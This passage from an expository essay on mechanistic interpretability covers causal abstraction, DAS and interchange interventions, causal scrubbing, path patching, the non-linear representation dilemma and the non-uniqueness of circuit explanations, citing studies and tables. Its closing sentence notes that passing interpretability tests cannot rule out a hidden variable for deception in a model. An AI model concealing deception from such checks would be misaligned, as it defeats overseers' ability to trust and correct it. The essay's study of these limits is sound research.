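| The range, stored as a single item | 72% | about 60% |

A swap for the second algorithm might use the range 2 to 6 dollars, with 1 dollar as the base and 8 dollars as the source. The correct answer for both is "no". Copying only the value of "above the lower limit" from the source to the base should change the base's answer to "yes", because 1 dollar is below the upper limit.

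The first two algorithms beat their random baselines by about 40 and 36 points, and the other two by 10 and 12. Alpaca's task accuracy is a rough upper limit on IIA because the algorithms never make mistakes but Alpaca does. A score can slightly exceed this limit because a swap sometimes corrects an error. The two successful algorithms are compatible because one adds a second variable to the other. Wu and colleagues note that even a score of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, but perhaps not the only one.

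The subspace also worked in new settings. A rotation trained with the range 5.49 to 8.49 dollars scored 95% with the range 2.51 to 5.51, and one trained on "yes" and "no" scored 83% when the prompt asked for "True" and "False". These results are better evidence than the original scores, because subspaces that the method found in a model with random weights scored up to 69% in the original setting but zero in new ones.

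The choice of test inputs can matter as much as the choice of subspace. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used Boundless DAS to study how models choose pronouns. For example, a text might call a technician "they", then call a customer "she", then need a pronoun for the technician. The model might retrieve the pronoun attached to the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow a stereotype about technicians. In Gemma-2-9B, the first two hypotheses both scored 100% on a mixed set of examples. Trinley and colleagues caution that two hypotheses can score alike on such a set because they predict the same pronoun. On examples designed to isolate the attached pronoun, the first hypothesis scored only 52%.

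### Causal scrubbing and path patching

An interchange intervention usually tests whether the output changes as predicted, while Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests whether it stays the same when it should. If h1 and h2 matter only through B1, a researcher can run the network on the input 1, 0, 0, 1 and replace the values of h1 and h2 with those from any input whose first pair also differs, and the answer should still be "true". Causal scrubbing makes random replacements of this kind throughout the network, working back from the output. Parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis get activations from unrelated inputs. The researcher then compares the network's average performance before and after the replacements.

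Causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs count as equivalent, and never intervenes on it. It also treats each path through the network separately, so a single run can mix activations from many inputs, which makes it stricter than IIA in some ways. But a hypothesis that every part is important and no two inputs are equivalent permits no real replacements, so it passes whatever the network does. Errors can also cancel in the average if the replacements help on some inputs and hurt on others. Jenner and colleagues conclude that causal scrubbing and IIA probably each accept some explanations that the other rejects.

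Path patching tests the connections between components instead of the components themselves. In the version from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the researcher changes the output of one attention head, lets the change reach only a chosen later component, and holds the other attention heads at their original values. The effect on the model's answer measures how much that route matters. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths. If only those paths matter, as hypothesised, feeding a different input into all the others should leave the behaviour unchanged.

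They applied path patching to a small transformer's ability to continue a repeated word, such as predicting "athan" after "N" near the end of a text about Nathan. In the simplest account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses the marks to find what followed the current token last time. On a scale where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the later heads altogether, the paths in this account explained 28%. Adding paths through which other early heads pass on information about the current token raised the figure to 49%. Path patching can show that an explanation leaves out much of what matters. But it doesn't test what a path computes, so it can't distinguish a path that carries B1 from one that carries something else equally important.

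### A search that failed

Long addition has an obvious intermediate variable, the carry. In each column, one adds the two digits and the incoming carry, writes the last digit of the sum, and carries 1 if the sum is 10 or more. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for this carry in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one taken after the first stage of post-training and the other after the last.

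Dalton chose pairs of four-digit problems in which changing the carry should change exactly one digit of the sum. For example, 1132 + 2243 = 3375 has no carry into the tens column, while 4517 + 1328 = 5845 has one. Giving the first problem the second one's carry should turn 3375 into 3385. Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 such pairs and used another 256 to choose among four layers, two positions in the model's written working, and three training runs. The best subspaces took up about half of the 4,096 dimensions.

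On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the predicted answer for one pair (1.6%) in the earlier version and eight pairs (12.5%) in the later one. A swap with no effect would score zero, because the predicted answer always differs from the original, so the later version showed a small effect. A 50% baseline does not apply, because the whole answer had to be right. In the later version, the other digits stayed intact 90.3% of the time, which suggests that most swaps did little. In the earlier version, they stayed intact only 62.5% of the time, so the swap often damaged the answer without changing the carry.

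The result is evidence against the claim that a linear subspace at one of those layers and positions lets a researcher set the carry as one would in the column method, and that about a thousand examples are enough to find it. The model may still have a carry variable, but spread it over several tokens or layers, or encode it in a way that only a non-linear alignment map would reveal. The training may also have missed a subspace that exists, or the model may add numbers by a method that has no carry. Dalton accepts that the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Probes predicted the carry somewhat better than guessing, with 71% to 74% accuracy at the end of the prompt against a baseline of 57%, but that shows only that some information about the carry is available.

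Failure to find a variable is more informative when the same search finds a different one. In the equality network, DAS found the two comparisons in the first layer but not the identity of the first object. Since the method worked in that layer, its failure to find the object's identity is decent evidence that the network doesn't use that variable there. The carry experiments had no comparable success. Dalton also tried pushing activations along the probe's direction and copying whole activations between problems, but neither reliably controlled the carry.

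### Someone has to propose the variable

Researchers have automated more and more of the search. DAS learns the directions, Boundless DAS learns how many to use, and the later HyperDAS trains another network to find where in the model to look. But *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that all of these methods take their training target from an algorithm that someone has already written down. Its own method replaces the algorithm with a request for a particular distribution of answers, but the request still refers to the values of a named variable. Causal scrubbing also needs a proposed algorithm. Path patching doesn't, but only because it doesn't specify what the paths compute.

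The wrong variable can look good if researchers don't test it against better candidates. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. For one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, two crude cues, which number is bigger and which unit is bigger, together explained 82% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer, and 76% when the lengths were close. The more obvious candidate, the true difference in length after converting to the same unit (on a logarithmic scale), explained 69% overall but only 2% in the close cases. A researcher who tested only that candidate might have accepted it because of the 69%. In swaps, subspaces for the differences in number and in unit also changed the answer more effectively than subspaces for the alternatives,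 including the converted lengths.

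## Why the mapping from network to algorithm must be limited

The searches in the previous section allowed only rotations as alignment maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, by Sutter, Minder and colleagues, proves that if researchers allow every invertible map, then under five assumptions any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task. The rival equality circuit, which passed with the help of an XNOR map, is an example of this general result. Without limits on the map, saying that a network implements a particular algorithm would add almost nothing to saying that it gets the right answers.

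### How the proof works

Suppose a network solves the equality task, and one of its hidden layers has different activations for each of the sixteen inputs. We can read each input as a binary number, so that 0, 0, 0, 0 is 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 is 12, and re-describe the layer with two coordinates that both hold this number. Normal runs on these two inputs then give (0, 0) and (12, 12).

To test whether the first coordinate holds B1, we take 0, 0, 0, 0 as the base and 1, 1, 0, 0 as the source. The swap gives (12, 0), which no input produces, so we can assign it any activations that nothing else uses. The algorithm predicts "true", because B1 is 1 in both inputs and B2 is 1 in the base, so we pick unused activations from which the rest of the network outputs "true". We can fill in all 16 × 15 = 240 mixed combinations the same way, and the network then passes every swap test.

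This procedure did not depend on B1. Suppose someone proposes instead that the first coordinate holds the identity of the first object. The combination (12, 0) now means that the first object is 1 while the second is still 0, so the first pair no longer matches and the algorithm predicts "false". We only have to assign (12, 0) to activations that lead to "false", which changes the table but not the network. We had to run the algorithm ourselves to fill in the table, so the map contains the algorithm's answers whether or not the network computes anything like it.

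The general proof gives each activation vector *h* that can occur before a swap a new description φ(*h*), in which every single coordinate identifies the whole vector:

if *h* ≠ *h*′, then φ(*h*)_i ≠ φ(*h*′)_i for every coordinate *i*

Each coordinate therefore carries enough information to compute any variable of any algorithm. If the algorithm has several steps, the proof goes through the layers in order and leaves at least one coordinate in each layer unswapped, which preserves the information that later steps need.

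### The five premises

The inputs have to be countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Text qualifies because there are finitely many tokens and every text has a finite length, and digital images qualify too. Countable inputs guarantee spare activations, because the normal runs and swaps use only countably many vectors and real numbers are uncountable. Computers store activations with finite precision, so in practice the supply is limited, but it is still enormous. A layer of sixteen 32-bit numbers has 2⁵¹² possible settings.

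One premise is that no layer loses information about the input. Some real networks violate it, including the hand-built equality network from the second section. Its four hidden units are all 0 for both the input 0, 0, 0, 0 and the input 1, 1, 0, 0. Swapping hidden activations between these inputs therefore changes nothing under any alignment map. The answer stays "true", so the network cannot implement the algorithm that stores the first object. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep all their inputs distinct. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs for a trained network on the equality task, repeated the check with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

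Every output must be reachable from every layer, so that suitable activations always exist for the map to use. This can fail in a language model because the final activation vector has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens, and some tokens might never receive the highest score. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The network must also be wide and deep enough to hold the algorithm. Each variable needs its own coordinate, a variable that depends on another must be in a later layer, and each layer needs a spare coordinate. An algorithm with a hundred sequential steps does not fit into a twelve-layer network. For the short algorithms that researchers usually propose, this is the least restrictive of the premises.

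Finally, the network has to solve the task. When nobody intervenes, the network and the algorithm must give the same output, and no alignment map can change what the network does on a normal run. Read strictly, this condition excludes any language model that makes mistakes on the task. But if the task is defined as whatever the network does, including its mistakes, then every network solves its own task, and the theorem covers every algorithm with the same outputs as the network.

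### What happens when researchers train the maps

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks which ones to swap. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network, which splits the activations into two parts, *u* and *v*, and computes

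*p* = *u* + F(*v*), *q* = *v* + G(*p*)

where F and G are small trained networks. One can always undo this by subtracting G(*p*) from *q* to get *v*, and then F(*v*) from *p* to get *u*. Stacking several such layers gives a more complex map.

They first repeated the DAS experiments on hierarchical equality, using a network with three hidden layers of sixteen neurons. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm with two comparisons fell sharply in the third layer, much as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found in later layers. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even a network with random weights, which cannot do the task, scored over 80% with the most complex map.

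The algorithm that stores the first object was an exception. It stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. The reversible network could memorise 1,000 training pairs, reaching over 99% on them, but it reached no more than 55% when trained on 1,280,000. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the network lacked the capacity for the very complicated map in the proof.

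Their distance measurements suggest why that map is so complicated. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two comparison results were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest inputs with different results were about 0.015 apart. At the input, these distances were 0.085 and 0.16. So the network had squeezed together inputs that differed only in which objects they contained. It still carried the identity of the first object, which is all the theorem requires, but in differences too small for a map of moderate size to use. This makes the theorem less worrying in practice, because a limited map may be unable to fit algorithms that depend on information the network has nearly discarded.

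A second task provides a clearer test, because the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. The network sees three pairs of objects and has to say whether the middle pair matches together with at least one of the others. One algorithm, And-Or-And, checks "first and middle" and "middle and last", and answers "true" if either holds. The other, And-Or, checks the middle pair, checks whether either of the other two matches, and requires both results. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the variables of And-Or-And in its second layer and another to store those of And-Or. They then tested each network for both algorithms:

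| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Algorithm tested | IIA with a linear map | IIA with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 75% | nearly 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 65% | about 100% |

Linear maps picked out the right algorithm both times, and non-linear maps could not tell the two apart.

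### Language models that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also studied the indirect object task, using Pythia, a family of open language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then answers with the other name.

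Of four models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, only the two larger ones learned the task. With non-linear maps, all four reached perfect IIA while their weights were still random. The two smaller models could also be aligned after training, though with lower scores. For the largest model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, even though the model only began to do the task around step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly along with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

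The theorem doesn't predict the results for models that fail the task, because they violate its last premise. These models can't implement the algorithm exactly under any map, since they give wrong answers even without interventions. They score well because IIA counts only the outputs after swaps, and a swap passes the activations through the map, which has learned the task from a million training examples. A high score may therefore reflect the map's ability rather than the model's. Comparing IIA with the model's ordinary accuracy is a simple check for this, although linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model.

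Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow more complex maps, the scores rise and there is no principled point at which to stop. Researchers had the same argument about probes some years earlier, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. They tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, or reporting its complexity along with its accuracy, but never agreed on a solution.

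### Rocks and walls

Philosophers met a version of this problem when they asked whether having a mind means running the right computation. As the philosopher Shagrir recounts, Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. In 1992, John Searle made a similar claim about a wall.

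We can match a rock's physical states to an automaton's states by defining the match after the fact. Suppose the rock passes through four slightly different physical states in four seconds, r1 to r4, and the automaton should go from A to B, back to A, and to B again. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock goes through that sequence. With other definitions, it could go through any other sequence of four states.

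Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's argument fails because a system must do more than match one sequence of states to implement a computation. It must also be disposed to make the right transitions from states it never happened to enter. If a rock has gone through states A, B, A, B, that is no reason to think it would have made the right transitions with a different input. Chalmers added that the states of an interesting computation have several parts, and the system must have a separate part for each.

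This reply did not end the debate. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defended the weaker result that, over a limited period, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a program. Shagrir argued that even the stricter theories allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. According to *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), some arguments in Putnam's style reproduce even the transitions that never happened, by defining states as arbitrary "or" combinations.

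Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem about networks as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. It meets the kind of demand Chalmers made, because it covers every input and every swap, and each variable has its own coordinate, which can be changed separately. But it claims less than Putnam's argument in one respect, because a network can implement only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, while Putnam's rock could implement any automaton.

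One response is that some mappings do all the computation themselves. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* points out that even a list of consecutive integers could "implement" any computation if one pairs the first step with 1, the second with 2, and so on. Such a mapping only lists the steps, and the table with 240 entries has the same defect because someone had to work out each answer before entering it.

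*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* requires relevant interventions, which excludes Putnam's rock because the rock is not physically organised to update the variables in question. This requirement alone does not answer the theorem, just as it did not exclude the rival circuit, because the interventions on the network are real. The requirement also needs a rule about which maps are acceptable.

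### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest rule is to allow only linear maps. The theorem's proof does not work for them, because a linear map's values on a few vectors determine its values on all their sums, so it cannot assign each mixed combination separately. Most researchers already use linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, notes that principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders and DAS with rotations all produce linear features, whose values come from projecting the activations onto a line.

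There is much evidence that linear maps work. Geiger and colleagues list successful searches in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and several other areas. One reason to expect this is that later parts of a network can easily read linearly available information. But all of these studies assumed linearity from the start, so although they show that many variables have a linear form, they could not have found variables that don't.

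Some evidence cited against the linear representation hypothesis may be compatible with it. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and the literature often cites both as non-linear. But a circle lies in a plane, so a linear map can isolate the plane and swap its contents. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argue that the hypothesis concerns whether features add and scale, not how many dimensions they have. In a model trained on Othello, researchers first found a non-linear representation of the board, but later work found a linear one by describing each square as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white".

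Two findings are harder to reconcile with the linear rule. The small recurrent network from the second section stores a symbol's position in the length of a vector. In a study of syntax by White and colleagues, a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure better than a linear one with the same number of parameters, though this shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it in a non-linear form.

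Theory doesn't guarantee linearity either. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) derives how abstract linear representations develop during training in simple networks. With a smooth nonlinear function (erf), the result was close to that of a purely linear network. With ReLU, which is closer to what many real networks use, it was very different. Whether linear maps are appropriate may therefore depend on the architecture, so carrying the rule over from one kind of network to another would be risky.

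Sutter and colleagues lean towards linearity for the indirect object task, because the linear map's score tracked the model's real performance, but they admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument. They advise deciding case by case. I put somewhat more weight on the experiment with And-Or-And and And-Or, where linear maps found the algorithm the researchers had built into the network. The test is still limited, because training had placed the variables in separate groups of neurons, which is the easiest case for a linear map.

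Some researchers require more than linearity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations with linear maps that cannot lengthen a vector, so they cannot amplify tiny differences like those in the equality network. More than one alignment can still exist between the same two models, as the paper notes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) distinguishes agreement under matching interventions from locating the variables. Such agreement carries over to any invertible re-description of a network, but only a constructive abstraction also establishes where in the network each variable is.

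### Asking for generalisation instead

Geiger and colleagues accept that the conditions for implementing an algorithm are easy to meet, and they look for other criteria for a good explanation. They suggest reading the proof as a method for controlling a network. They also compare the theorem with older results in which a certain kind of behaviour guarantees a matching internal structure, such as the claim that every good regulator of a system must contain a model of it. The people who proved those older results usually presented them as good news.

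But researchers usually want to predict from a small sample of a model's behaviour what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. The task itself may also have no exact boundary. A benchmark for summarising text, for example, doesn't contain every text one might want to summarise. A map made of memorised answers is useless for such predictions because it has no entry for a new input. This is why Geiger and colleagues prefer native variables, as in their example of the child and the arrows. They doubt that one rule about maps will suit every system, and think the right restrictions may differ between brains and artificial networks, or between tasks.

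Sutter and colleagues similarly note that their own proof requires perfect information about the network and every swap, which they describe as an extreme form of overfitting. The proof does not guarantee that the map will work on inputs it was not built for. One of their experiments supports this. In the main indirect object tests, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When the two sets had entirely separate names, the non-linear map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. It still scored perfectly on the trained model, where the linear map scored reasonably well.

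This is encouraging, since testing on new names separated a model that does the task from one that can't. But it does not show that generalisation can separate two algorithms that both give the right answers. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, the non-linear maps still fitted the wrong algorithm almost perfectly on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Ordinary held-out data is therefore too weak a test, and the inputs have to be new in a way that matters for the hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues also leave open why such maps generalise as well as they do.

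### Two inputs that always agree

Limiting the maps does not solve every problem. For example, suppose a causal model has two inputs, X1 and X2. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so X1 is the only input that affects the output. Now suppose we consider only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Someone now proposes a simpler model in which Y2 copies Y1 and the output Y3 copies Y2. They match Y1 to X2, Y2 to X3, and Y3 to X5. This gives the wrong input the credit, but it passes the test:

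| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention | Network's (X2, X3, X5) | Simple model's (Y1, Y2, Y3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0) | set X3 and Y2 to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | set X3 and Y2 to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The mistake shows up only in the last row, which uses an input we had excluded. Each high-level variable just takes its value from one low-level variable, so the alignment map is already as simple as possible, and no limit on the complexity of maps would help.

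Every explanation unavoidably depends on assumptions about the inputs, because for any explanation that holds on a given set of inputs, one can construct a system that behaves the same way on that set and differently outside it. But the simple model is wrong about which input produces the output even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), where all its predictions are correct. That error is also why it fails on (1, 0).

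Another answer is to attach the condition to the explanation, as in "this holds when X1 equals X2". Explanations limited to typical inputs can be useful, since networks often learn rules that work nearly all the time and fail on carefully chosen exceptions. With the condition attached, the simple model no longer makes false predictions, but it is still an incorrect account of the mechanism because it has the wrong cause.

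A more direct remedy is to intervene on the inputs separately. If we set X2 to 1 and leave X1 at 0, the output stays 0, while the simple model predicts 1. The puzzle arises only because the test changes the intermediate variables and treats the two inputs as a single input with two possible values. In a language model, the two inputs might be properties of a prompt that always occur together in the test set. Researchers then have to write prompts that separate them, as Trinley and colleagues did for the pronoun attached to a person and the most recent pronoun.

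## Whether only one explanation passes the tests

Several explanations may pass the tests even when researchers agree on which alignment maps to allow and choose their test inputs well. How much this matters depends on how many pass, how much they disagree, and whether a further assumption would rule out all but one.

### When two explanations conflict

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine its value. Suppose a model predicts *y* = (*a* + *b*)*x*, and the data fit *y* = 5*x*. Then *a* + *b* must be 5, but *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 would fit the data exactly as well as *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, however much data of the same kind we collected. Only the sum is identifiable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that are indistinguishable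 given the evidence. They want interpretability researchers to state which class their evidence identifies.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied the idea to explanations of networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the stated criteria, up to harmless relabelling such as exchanging 0 and 1. Two explanations conflict if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations at different levels of detail can both be true. But the first section's network, which adds three numbers only at the end, has two accounts that conflict, one with *a* + *b* and one with *b* + *c*.

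### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden layers of three neurons each is small enough for an almost exhaustive search.

They first searched for circuits by trying every selection of neurons and connections, deleting the rest, and keeping the circuits that still computed XOR without error. They then tried to read each remaining neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value follows from the gates before it. In one network they found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

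They also worked in the other direction, starting from two logical formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate variables with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each formula, not counting mappings already contained in a larger one.

One neuron from another of their XOR networks helps to explain the large number of readings. To read it as a gate, one has to choose a threshold above which its activation counts as 1:

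| Inputs | Neuron's activation | Value with threshold 0.321 | Value with threshold −0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | between the two | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes "neither input is 1" with the higher threshold and "not both inputs are 1" with the lower one. Whichever function is chosen, a second neuron can be read as computing the other, and together they give XOR. The readings differ on which neuron computes which function, but both functions are coarse versions of the number of inputs that are 1, which would be visible if the neuron could have three values instead of two. The rule that every variable must be binary therefore accounts for part of the number of explanations that pass.

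Some of the other alternatives are even more alike. In the same network, four of 56 formulas for XOR passed the swap test. One uses the variables "at least one input is 1" and "not both are 1". Another uses their opposites, "neither is 1" and "both are 1", in the same neurons, so the two formulas differ only in their labels. Either of two neurons could also hold "at least one input is 1", which changes the variable's location but hardly changes the mechanism. The raw counts therefore exaggerate how many substantially different explanations there are, but the criteria still do not single one out.

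Among networks that had at least one explanation, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search for circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped the larger circuits to save time.

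Larger networks have more spare capacity, so a network that must use its capacity for several tasks might allow fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues tested this by training networks on one to six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, and any change beyond that was too small to distinguish from noise. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which learn many tasks, but they also have far more neurons per layer.

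Researchers can't exhaustively search a realistic network, but they can search part of one. Méloux and colleagues trained a classifier with small final layers to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in those layers alone. Each of these can be joined to all the earlier layers to make a circuit for the full classifier, so the full classifier has at least as many.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

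Similar questions arise when researchers show that a group of neurons matters in a pretrained language model. One essay reported that removing 18 neurons changed a model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) later tested how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and different neurons.

For each question, Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons: the six with the largest measured effects on the answer, and the next six according to a gradient estimate. Yavuz then intervened on all 4,096 (2¹²) subsets of these neurons and measured the margin, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a particular rival answer. An intervention that pushes the margin below zero flips the model's preference to the rival.

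One of the two studies used chains of two facts. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to work out that the character is Simba and then that the killer is Scar. Yavuz ran the model on the question of who the main character is, and copied the 12 neurons' activations into the run on the full question. This usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", and in other chains from the final answer to the intermediate one. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

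| Model | Chains tested | Chains that all 12 neurons flip | Flipped chains where two subsets with no shared neuron each suffice | Median size of the smallest flipping subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, two entirely different sets of neurons could each change the answer. Yavuz identified these sets from the margin and did not check what the model would write. Such sets were more common when the model was less confident, existing in 13 of the 15 chains with a margin below 4 and in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This comparison is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results. The more confident chains also differ in content.

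A simple example shows why we should expect this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2.8, any six neurons are enough to flip the answer, so the group splits into two halves that each suffice. If the margin is 4.2, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine overlap. The neurons work the same way in both cases, so whether a set looks unique can depend on how large an effect the researcher requires.

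These results count against calling any one small set of neurons *the* mechanism. They are weaker evidence that the model has rival variables. A single variable, such as which character the question is about, could be spread over all 12 neurons, and half of them might carry enough of it to change the answer.

In the other study, Yavuz found a group of 12 neurons that passed the usual checks without carrying anything specific to the question. Qwen3-0.6B was given ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the margin between the answers by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to the effect of the group, which was similar on rephrased questions and on ten new ones.

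Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by 0.12 around values of about 2.5. The model's answer depended on that steady level, which zeroing the neurons removed, but the neurons showed no sign of holding information about Paris in particular. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a similar problem with circuits made of larger components. Disabling one task's circuit did more damage than disabling random components, but it harmed performance on an unrelated task about as much as on the circuit's own task.

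The groups in the two-fact study were more specific to their own chains. Patching the same neurons in other chains lowered the margin by a median of only 9% to 18%, compared with over 150% in their own chain. But patching in activations from an unrelated chain's full question disrupted the answer considerably, so part of the effect did not depend on supplying "Simba".

### Copies of one mechanism

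Many apparently rival explanations might describe redundant copies of the same information. If a network sends that information along several routes, a search for a small circuit has to keep some routes and drop others, and slight changes in the data can change which ones it keeps.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found good evidence that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. They studied five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits, which looked specialised for rarer or more common words. But connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most ranges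 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between the ranges also worked. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same methods detected the difference.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found largely different circuits in GPT-2 that could each do the indirect object task with every other connection set to zero. Each new search penalized reusing connections from earlier circuits. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common, and both answered every example correctly. Across twenty circuits, only 11 of the 7,382 connections appeared in all of them.

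Chen and colleagues argue that because all these circuits exist in the unmodified model, they are not backups in the usual sense of parts that become active only after researchers disable the main ones. Removing either of the two circuits from the full model also reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though nearly all of the other remained, so neither could simply take over for the other.

But some of their results suggest a common mechanism. When they intersected circuits until only 11 connections remained, those 11 still gave over 90% accuracy. So circuits that share few connections can still share most of what the task needs. Stricter criteria also made circuits more alike. With a different search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections when a circuit only had to give the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, and 34% when it had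 to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

Other explanations that seem to compete may apply to different inputs. When Chen and colleagues banned three especially important connections, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, but they could find one for each of the two orders in which the names appear. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same tasks and found that circuits often failed to carry over from one variant to the other. Explanations of different inputs do not conflict, because a model may use different mechanisms for inputs that researchers group under one task name.

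### Simplicity

Preferring the simplest explanation would remove many candidates, but in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues it never left exactly one. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. When two neurons can hold the same variable equally well, the resulting explanations are the same size, so we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

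*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecified explanations from overdetermined behaviour. Explanations are underspecified when the evidence is too weak to distinguish between them, and limiting their complexity can help. Behaviour is overdetermined when several mechanisms in the network could each produce it alone. Choosing only the smallest mechanism then gives an incomplete account. It is better to intervene more precisely, for instance by disabling two suspected mechanisms separately and then together.

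### Managing without uniqueness

People who use explanations to predict and control a model may not need a unique one. Méloux and colleagues compare multiple explanations of a model to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. In the dispute over swaps that work through normally inactive pathways, defenders of DAS likewise replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still support prediction and manipulation.

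Unlike the two formulations of mechanics, which agree on every prediction, tested or not, rival explanations of a network may agree only on the tests researchers happened to run. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, explanations that fit the same data can diverge arbitrarily on new data. Control is also not enough to show that a model has no variable for deception, because a rival explanation that includes one might pass the same tests.

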